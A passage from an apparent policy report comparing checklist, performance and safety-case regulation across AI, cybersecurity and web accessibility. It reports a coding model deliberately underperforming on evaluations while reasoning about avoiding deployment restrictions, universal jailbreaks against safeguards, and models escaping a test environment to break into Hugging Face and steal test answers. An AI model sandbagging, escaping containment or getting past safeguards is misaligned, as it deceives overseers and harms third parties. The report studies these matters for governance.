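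Coglianese and Lazer's choice depends on how alike the firms are and whether the regulator can measure the result.

| | Regulator can measure the result | Regulator can't measure the result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike | Prescribe the method or set the result | Prescribe the method |
| Firms differ | Set the result | Require planning |

A performance rule would let the CV company adopt a better technique without waiting for anyone to revise a list. But the test has to resemble real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

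AI models can also perform differently when tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

For the worst risks, a regulator can't wait for results before judging a developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers also build different systems and know much more about them than officials do, so advanced AI belongs in the bottom right of the table, where Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning.

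Some evidence suggests that mandatory planning works. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied American states that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Factories in those states cut their reported releases by more than factories elsewhere. But factories can measure their chemicals, while AI developers have no similar figure for the chance of a catastrophe. The regulator therefore has to judge the plan itself, which the firm usually has an interest in keeping cheap.

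### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It gives the regulator more to judge than a checklist does. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its platform is safe, and the regulator can reject the explanation.

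Suppose the CV company has to make such a case for human oversight. It claims that recruiters will usually rescue a suitable applicant whom the software ranks too low. An employer's recruiters read the top 30 applications for each job and a random tenth of the rest. All figures here are invented.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter opens the low-ranked application | Usage records | 10% of the time |
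| The recruiter recognises that the applicant is suitable | Trial with planted applications | 70% of those opened |
| The recruiter moves the applicant up the list | The same trial | 90% of those recognised |

The argument needs every step to succeed, so the company multiplies the rates:

chance of rescue = 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 6.3%

The claim is false, even if the product's checklist accurately records an override button, a manual page and a training course. The calculation also shows what to fix, since perfect training would raise the chance of rescue to only 9%, while getting recruiters to open half of the low-ranked applications would raise it to 31.5%.

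The company could still hide the problem by choosing a claim that is easier to support, such as that recruiters "are able to" correct the ranking. So a reviewer has to ask whether the claim is the right one before checking the evidence for it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed the year before.

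Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. A careful safety case should have revealed it. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work although its representative hadn't read BAE's reports.

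This is a serious objection to replacing checklists with safety cases, because the safety case had itself become an item to complete. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format encourages this, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they tried to show that it is dangerous.

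Defenders reply that the Nimrod team did the job badly and would have done no better with a checklist. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method but rename it the "risk case", to remind people that they were looking for dangers. He wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, partly meets Leveson's objection by requiring an active search for "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might be wrong. At the CV company, one defeater would be that recruiters read more carefully during the trial because they knew about it.

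These changes are sensible, but each depends on someone who is willing to find problems and has the authority to delay the product. QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check but did not provide one.

### Safety arguments from AI developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already has much of the structure of a safety case. When a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each one to safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards in an appendix but warns readers not to treat them as "a definitive checklist".

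The GPT-5.3-Codex system card contains a public summary of one such report, on people misusing the model for cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards on many different topics. OpenAI accepted that unknown ones might exist, but judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", primarily because:

- finding a universal jailbreak would be difficult;
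- monitoring could still catch people who used one;
- OpenAI expected to discover and fix any that became public.

The same document reports test results that readers can use to check these reasons. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one part of the safeguards and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that obtained prohibited answers to roughly 78% of test requests within 200 tries. On deliberately difficult examples, the automatic monitor caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged.

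The ten-hour result considerably weakens the first reason but doesn't settle the matter, because the institute's staff are specialists with early access, and an ordinary user who tried 200 times might trigger OpenAI's account checks. Still, a reader can see which reason is weak and how much the conclusion depends on it. A line reading "red-team testing completed" would also have been true, but much less useful because it would have shown neither.

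OpenAI has since adopted safety cases by name in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), along with a review each time a model moves from research to use by staff, and from there to public release. It also described some controls that could serve as evidence, such as a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure is precise and testable, but a safety case would also have to explain why 35 seconds is fast enough, given what a model could do in that time.

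### California lets developers write their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, is a management-based law. Since January 2026, it has required large developers of frontier AI to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also not make misleading statements about their compliance. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Jenner & Block, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

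SB 53 gives a company's own document legal force from the start, whereas Edelman described courts slowly adopting employers' interpretations of the law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, as saying of developers, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," and adding that they then have to follow through.

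This approach lets developers write rules that suit their own systems and revise them as the systems change, which a legislature could hardly do every few months. But a precise promise gives the authorities something to enforce, so a vague one is safer for the company, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise it to promise less.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the framework, this level means that a model removes obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

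OpenAI had set a threshold on each of three cybersecurity tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. In one, which simulates attacks on company networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. But it failed every challenge in a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the bar for a High rating, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

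The dispute was about which safeguards the rating triggered. The framework's table has a column for capabilities, one for the risks they create and one for the safeguards OpenAI requires. The entries for High cybersecurity are, in shortened form:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Removes obstacles to large-scale cyber operations |
| Risk | More attacks on a larger scale. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to get past OpenAI's controls could stop OpenAI from managing all its other risks |
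| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |

Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Misalignment means the model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it.

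The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy, so on the group's reading, the model's High cybersecurity rating was enough to require them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that had both a High cybersecurity rating and long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It had added a note to the system card admitting that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promising to clarify the intended meaning in later versions.

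Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the wording before the release. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards are meant to address the risks listed beside them, and the misalignment risk depends on autonomy. Another table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a High-rated model. But under the framework, "lack of autonomous capability" is also one of the claims a developer can make when arguing that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. That suggests OpenAI should have argued the point in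 a Safeguards Report, with evidence, instead of using it as a reason not to produce one.

The evidence would have been thin. OpenAI acknowledged having no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer terminal tasks. It had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, and thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring happened after the fact, so by OpenAI's account it wouldn't have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. Apollo Research also warned that the model's skill at sabotage might weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being incapable of harm, although Apollo's tests were short and told the model to commit sabotage.

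OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability although it couldn't show this, but proceeded as if the model didn't have long-range autonomy although it couldn't properly test for it. The system card doesn't explain why OpenAI handled uncertainty differently in the two judgements. A rule requiring reasons should at least make a company explain such a difference.

The California Attorney General's office, which enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. It doesn't appear to have announced any finding on the complaint since, so nobody knows which reading a court would accept.

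### What happened after the complaint

In July 2026, two OpenAI models more advanced than GPT-5.3-Codex escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026). The models reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. The incident shows how quickly an argument based on a model's limits can become outdated, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy in February.

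The attack started another argument over wording. OpenAI's framework has a higher level, "Critical", at which the company promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One of the two ways a model can reach that level is by developing working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the July models met this definition on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and said it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI rated its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical.

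In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach. Under the new framework, OpenAI assigns each model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. In September, the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major releases since May. The company had assessed the newer models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

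The September complaint is easier to check than the February one. Anyone can see whether a system card contains four numbers, but deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk takes expertise and access to the company. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but a regulator could find out with one request. Even a law based on reasons seems to need a few items that outsiders can check.

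On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem common to all major AI developers, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

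The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Both are much older and broader than SB 53, and neither requires a developer to have published a framework. If the nuisance claim succeeds, a judge could order OpenAI to change its practices because they endangered the public, even if its own policy allowed them.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

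Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoided one of OpenAI's difficulties by writing its rule differently. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, and the threshold applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

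This kind of rule lets a company act before it has a conclusive test, which is useful when testing methods lag behind the models. OpenAI might have settled the autonomy question in February more cautiously under similar wording. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. A developer could declare a threshold met when that suited it, or keep expecting slower progress while the safeguards were inconvenient.

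METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did look at the observed evidence. Anthropic gave it access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review published the same month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

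An outside reviewer should find this sort of error, and checking only that a risk report was published would not have revealed it. But the public can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

### How much outside checking the laws require

Anthropic chose to give METR access. SB 53 requires developers to say how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't make them hire any. The Paypers, a trade publication, describes New York's similar law in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois one in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers can follow the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

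| Rule | What it adds | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | The state can investigate; no compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Developers register with the state |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Independent audits of large developers | Every year from 2028 |
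| EU code of practice | Safety framework and a report on each model for the AI Office | Independent evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions |

The EU code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The second exception is realistic while few organisations can do the work, but it means that models get less outside checking when evaluators are scarce.

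Illinois goes furthest, as the first state to require annual independent audits. Before February, an auditor might have asked OpenAI what its safeguards column meant, while the answer could still have affected the release. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own framework won't discover that the framework is too weak. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, it may prefer a firm that asks fewer questions.

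OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also backs two California bills that would set up a system for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors. Those standards would need to cover auditors' access to internal evidence as well as their qualifications, since even a skilled auditor can't test an argument if the company withholds the evidence for it.

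## Whether security checklists prevent breaches

Illinois's audits of AI developers don't start until 2028, but companies have paid outsiders to check their computer security for decades. Security checklists also have a clear aim, to keep attackers out, so researchers can ask whether companies that complete them suffer fewer breaches. This is hard to answer because most organisations rarely suffer a serious attack, and many of those that do don't disclose it.

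### Cyber Essentials and its five controls

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations from common, unsophisticated attacks over the internet. To earn a certificate, an organisation has to:

- use firewalls, so that outsiders can reach only the services they need;
- set up its computers securely and remove functions it doesn't use;
- limit each person's account to what that person's job requires;
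- block malicious software;
- install security updates.

For Cyber Essentials certification, an assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) put the number of certified organisations at 31,294 in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

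The controls do well in technical tests. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) took a random sample of 200 known software flaws, 137 of which affected at least one of the small firms whose networks it modelled. The five controls fully blocked 69% of the 137, partly blocked 29% and failed to block 1.5%.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research on security controls, explains why real firms probably get less protection than this. The test assumed that firms install updates promptly, which they often don't. It also drew flaws at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that give them the most access for the least effort. Only about 5% of known flaws are ever used in real attacks, so blocking 98% of flaws may not stop 98% of attacks.

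### Fewer insurance claims

Insurance data come closer to measuring harm. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's security agency, found that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. The *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* from IASME, the company that runs the scheme, puts the figure at 92%. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister quoted the higher figure and said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits.

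The figures don't prove this, because firms that apply for a certificate may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect at all:

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 certified firms | 950 | 50 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 uncertified firms | 300 | 700 | 73 |

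The certified firms make 80% fewer claims, although the certificate did nothing.

Ransomware, in which attackers lock a firm's files and demand payment, is a real example of this problem. A study cited in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* found that 69% of victims with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. But a second login check doesn't help a firm recover locked files. The most likely explanation is that firms that use multi-factor authentication also tend to have good backups.

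Selection can also make controls look less effective than they are, if the firms that attackers target most spend the most on security. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can give spurious results for reasons like these.

In its survey, Pye Tait asked 606 current and former certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Respondents may have overstated how much they would have done, but the answers suggest that many holders were already careful. However, 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Those firms were not necessarily unusually careful, though they may have differed from other firms in other ways.

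The wealth manager St James's Place provides a better test because it requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of advisers, so careless firms in the network can't opt out. According to IASME, the company reports a fall of about 80% in security incidents, which it attributes to the scheme. IASME's summary mentions no comparison group, however, so other security improvements made at the same time could explain part of the fall.

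Cyber Essentials probably prevents some breaches, especially at firms that had neglected the basics, but nobody has measured how many. The scheme plausibly helps by making firms notice neglected equipment. One large business told Pye Tait that it had drawn their attention to 500–600 machines near the end of their supported life. Manufacturers stop fixing security flaws in software they no longer support, and the insurer Coalition found that customers using such software had 3.69 times the odds of a claim.

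### Having a control and using it well

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* examined 18 studies of real organisations facing real attackers. The most effective measure was reducing the number of ways into a network (its attack surface), for example by closing unneeded connections. The second most effective was installing updates quickly. Both are matters of degree, so a yes or no on a checklist shows little about how well a firm does them.

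According to the review, Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of an attacker taking over an individual account by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest fall in claims. Perhaps some organisations had protected most accounts and left a few open, or Marsh's larger clients faced more skilful attackers.

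The review concludes that policies mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. This conclusion goes further than the review's evidence, because the studies compared organisations' security and didn't test what happens when a government makes a control compulsory. A checklist can also specify how well to do something. Cafcass, a public body that advises English family courts, told Pye Tait that it now installs security updates within 14 days of release, which an assessor can check.

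More recent work hasn't settled the question:

- *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025) compared eleven groups of technical controls and found none that correlated very strongly with preventing breaches. It recommends using several layers of protection.
- *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) assessed 15 organisations before and after they adopted new controls. The four financial firms improved least, by 4–9%. The study suggests that banking and payment-card rules had already made them more secure, which would be a point in favour of compulsory controls. But that is only a likely explanation, and the study relies on exposure measures and calculated likelihood scores.
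- *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, compares insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums they spend on claims. The best quarter of large American cyber insurers had ratios 29% below the market average. The paper credits this partly to the controls that insurers demand from customers, but it also credits careful choice of customers, which is selection again.

A breach at a firm with a completed checklist could have happened because an item was wrong, because nobody carried it out, or because the firm carried it out only for the audit. These failures have different remedies, but critics often blame checklists in general.

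### When the item is wrong

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed its security standard perfectly. Six researchers read three American standards line by line and listed every instruction that could leave a weakness. They then asked four experts who worked with the standards to judge a sample of these problems.

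| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Experts checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The tax standard, for example, let technicians restore a backup after an attack without checking whether the attacker had infected the backup too. The electricity standard required companies to keep logs for only 90 days, although attackers can stay in a network for years before anyone notices. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months, so the records could be gone by the time a rejected job applicant complains after a year.

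This is strong evidence that perfect compliance can leave serious gaps, but it doesn't show how often those gaps lead to breaches. The researchers prioritised the most serious problems when choosing the sample, so the share that experts confirmed may not hold for all 148. The electricity expert, who had helped write that family of standards, said its other documents fill some of the gaps. Many organisations also do more than a standard requires. New York City's security team, which checked the tax standard, already had a system that automatically raises an alarm when an unknown device joins the network. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes other organisations that add their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes.

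For years, security standards required regular password changes so that a stolen password would soon stop working. But people who have to keep inventing passwords tend to write them down near their desks or make small, predictable changes to the old ones. In 2017, NIST advised organisations to stop requiring routine changes. The tax standard still required them when Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues studied it in 2017 and 2018.

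The rule survived because the tax authority had copied a large part of its standard from an older NIST document and didn't update it when NIST revised its own documents. The copied part contained 40 of the 81 problems. An engineer who knew the new advice couldn't simply follow it, because the auditor would mark the missing password rule as a failure. The researchers point out that the standard forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made without it.

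None of the three standards had a clear process for reporting such faults. The researchers tried nine times over three months to tell the tax authority and received only automated replies. The payment-card council was more responsive and changed a rule about which parts of a network its standard covers. Companies that use the European AI standards will need a clear way to report mistakes in them.

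Stale checklist items do the most damage when an opponent can exploit them. The electricity expert worried that attackers would read the public standard and target smaller power stations, which have to follow fewer controls. People who want to misuse a language model will similarly look for attacks that its developer's tests don't cover, but nobody is likely to search for a missing test on foreign degrees.

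Many American states require companies to tell customers about a data breach but excuse them if the stolen data was encrypted. This gives a hospital a legal reason to spend its security budget on encryption before measures such as staff training. Encryption helps when a thief steals a laptop, because the data can't be read without the key, but it helps much less when an employee with a valid login misuses patients' records.

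*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found no evidence that American hospitals using encryption had fewer publicised data losses. Losses from insider fraud and missing equipment rose. Staff may have taken less care once they believed the data was safe, or hospitals with more to lose may have been more likely to buy encryption. The findings are a reason for caution about rewarding a single control, but they don't show that encryption is useless.

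Broader exemptions may do less to distort spending. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they have appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A firm can't qualify just by encrypting its data, but it still has more reason to adopt the measures the framework lists than a newer one that might work better. The Texas defence for companies that follow NIST's AI profile could have the same effect.

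The payment-card standard gave companies a reason to avoid some controls. If a company had automated monitoring of wireless devices, the auditor had to check that it worked properly, but a company without the monitoring passed because there was nothing to check. An AI rule could create the same incentive if auditors examined the quality of bias tests only at companies that choose to run them.

### When nobody carries out the item

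A good standard doesn't help if auditors certify companies that ignore it. The payment-card standard, which the major card brands created, applies to every business that handles card data, but only merchants with more than about a million transactions a year may need an on-site audit. The rest fill in a questionnaire and pay a scanning company to test their website from outside.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners by building an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and the rules require merchants to fix 26 of the 29. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the card industry. They fixed only the flaws they had to fix to pass each scan, then counted those that remained.

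| Scanner | Industry approval | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (same technology) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six certified a shop that still sent customers' login details without encryption. None detected that an attacker could type database commands into the login form, a well-known method of stealing data. The researchers then ran a limited set of checks on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. They didn't measure how many of these sites suffered a breach.

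Part of the problem may be that merchants choose and pay their scanners. The founder of an approved scanning company said in eWEEK's *Security Experts* (2007) that some customers had disputed the company's findings because they needed to pass, and that it had sent them to another vendor it thought would pass them. The remark is old and comes from one company, but AI developers will have the same incentive when they choose an auditor.

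Adding items to the standard wouldn't fix this, because it already prohibited most of the planted flaws. It would be better to test the auditors. An AI supervisor could build CV-screening software that deliberately marks down people with foreign degrees, send it to several auditors and see which of them noticed. This would be fairly cheap, since Rahaman and colleagues spent $1,198 on scans.

Sometimes an item goes undone because everyone thinks it is someone else's job. The electricity regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 security violations between 2015 and 2018, and said confusion about who owned which tasks was a key problem. The CV company's tickets name an owner, which should help if the owner has time for the work.

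### When the work is only for the audit

An organisation can carry out all the items on a checklist properly in the month of the audit and neglect them for the rest of the year. A payment-card assessor told Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues that companies often delay repairs, then assign one or two people full-time for 30–40 days before an inspection to finish them. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a tax-data audit, and electricity companies often spend a year preparing for theirs.

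The evidence that security lapses after an audit comes mostly from what auditors have seen, which is weaker evidence than the scanner experiment. No study here measured the same controls before, during and after an audit, and long preparation doesn't prove that security lapses afterwards. A lapse is still plausible, particularly for tasks that never end, such as installing updates, where an organisation that installed every update in March can be exposed by May.

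AI systems have the same weakness, as the credit-advice chatbot example showed. Automated tests after every change and unannounced inspections are good defences, but neither helps if the test itself is wrong, because the company would then repeat the mistake all year.

### Target

In September 2013, auditors certified that the American retailer Target complied with the payment-card standard. Attackers broke in that November and went on to steal the details of 40 million payment cards. The breach shows that a certificate doesn't guarantee security. People often cite it as proof that compliance doesn't bring security, but a single breach can't show whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches than others.

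A US Senate committee's staff report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), concluded that the attackers entered using login details stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor. They then moved from a less sensitive part of the network to the systems that held customers' data. Target's security software raised several warnings, but the company apparently didn't respond.

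The case fits all three explanations to some extent. The standard may have been at fault, because the version that Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues later examined let a company pass with no security controls outside the part of the network that held card data. The auditors may have certified faulty barriers between that part and the rest of the network. Or Target may have met the standard in September and let its security slip by November. The case also suggests a further weakness, since Target had installed the right kind of alarm, which an auditor could have checked off, but its warnings went unanswered.

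British organisations have also suffered attacks while certified. *Mind the security gap*, a University of Strathclyde dissertation on Cyber Essentials, asks whether the fault lay in the controls, the detailed requirements or the choice of which systems to certify. To answer that, an investigator needs records of how the controls were working on the day of the attack as well as the day of the audit.

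## How much of web accessibility a checklist can test

Checklists are easier to evaluate in accessibility than in security, where researchers can't see the attacks that a control prevented. Accessibility researchers can check a website against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) and then watch disabled people try to use the site. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, wrote and published the guidelines.

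### The guidelines and the laws that adopt them

WCAG has four principles. People should be able to perceive what is on a page, operate it and understand it, and the page should be robust enough to work with their browser and any assistive technology they use. Each principle has guidelines, and each guideline has success criteria, which are statements that a tester can judge true or false. For example, one criterion requires normal-sized text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background.

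Every criterion is rated Level A, AA or AAA. A page conforms to Level AA if it meets all the A and AA criteria, and most accessibility laws require this level.

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans disability discrimination by US state and local governments. A 2024 federal rule made Level AA of WCAG 2.1, the 2018 version, the standard for their websites and apps. Governments serving at least 50,000 people originally had to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it to 26 April 2027 and gave smaller governments until 26 April 2028.

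In May, the National Federation of the Blind sued over the delay. According to the lawyers Jenkins and Vu (2026), the federation argues that the government should have consulted the public first and that the decision was arbitrary. In November, Sims (2026) still treated the new dates as current in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*.

The European Union has two main web accessibility laws. A 2016 directive covers public-sector websites and apps. The European Accessibility Act extends similar duties to private services such as online shops and banking, and has applied since 28 June 2025, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026). Neither law lists the criteria, which developers find in EN 301 549, a European standard that includes WCAG's A and AA criteria. Under the 2016 directive, following that standard gives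 a presumption of conformity, as following harmonised standards will under the AI Act.

The American rule shows how hard it is to keep such a list current. It is tied to the 2018 text, although W3C has since published WCAG 2.2. The web page the rule cites now carries a banner reading "This version is outdated!" W3C also updates the explanatory pages linked from that text, and the Department of Justice complained that these changes leave governments unsure what they have to do.

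### Alt text that reads "image"

Suppose a council publishes its bin collection dates as a picture of a calendar. A blind resident uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. For a picture, it reads the alt text, a description the developer puts in the page's code. WCAG requires alt text to serve the same purpose as the picture, so here it should give the dates or say where to find them in writing. If the developer types "image", the resident hears only that word and doesn't learn the dates.

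A simple scanner checks only that the alt text exists, so it passes the calendar. The UK Department for Education's *Accessibility tools and testing* uses alt text as its example of how scanners can give false assurance.

Better scanners also flag suspicious alt text. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility group at Utah State University, scanned a million home pages and found that 18.5% of images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 13.4% had questionable text, such as "image", a file name or a repeat of nearby text. But these scanners would probably accept "council calendar", which is no more useful to the resident.

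A competent human tester would fail both descriptions, so the criterion itself is sound. But testers don't always agree. In a 2010 study by Brajnik and colleagues, 22 experts and 27 non-experts checked pages against WCAG 2.0. For half of the criteria, they didn't reach 80% agreement on whether a page had a problem. The experts missed 32% of the real problems, and 20% of the problems they reported weren't real.

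### How many barriers scanners find

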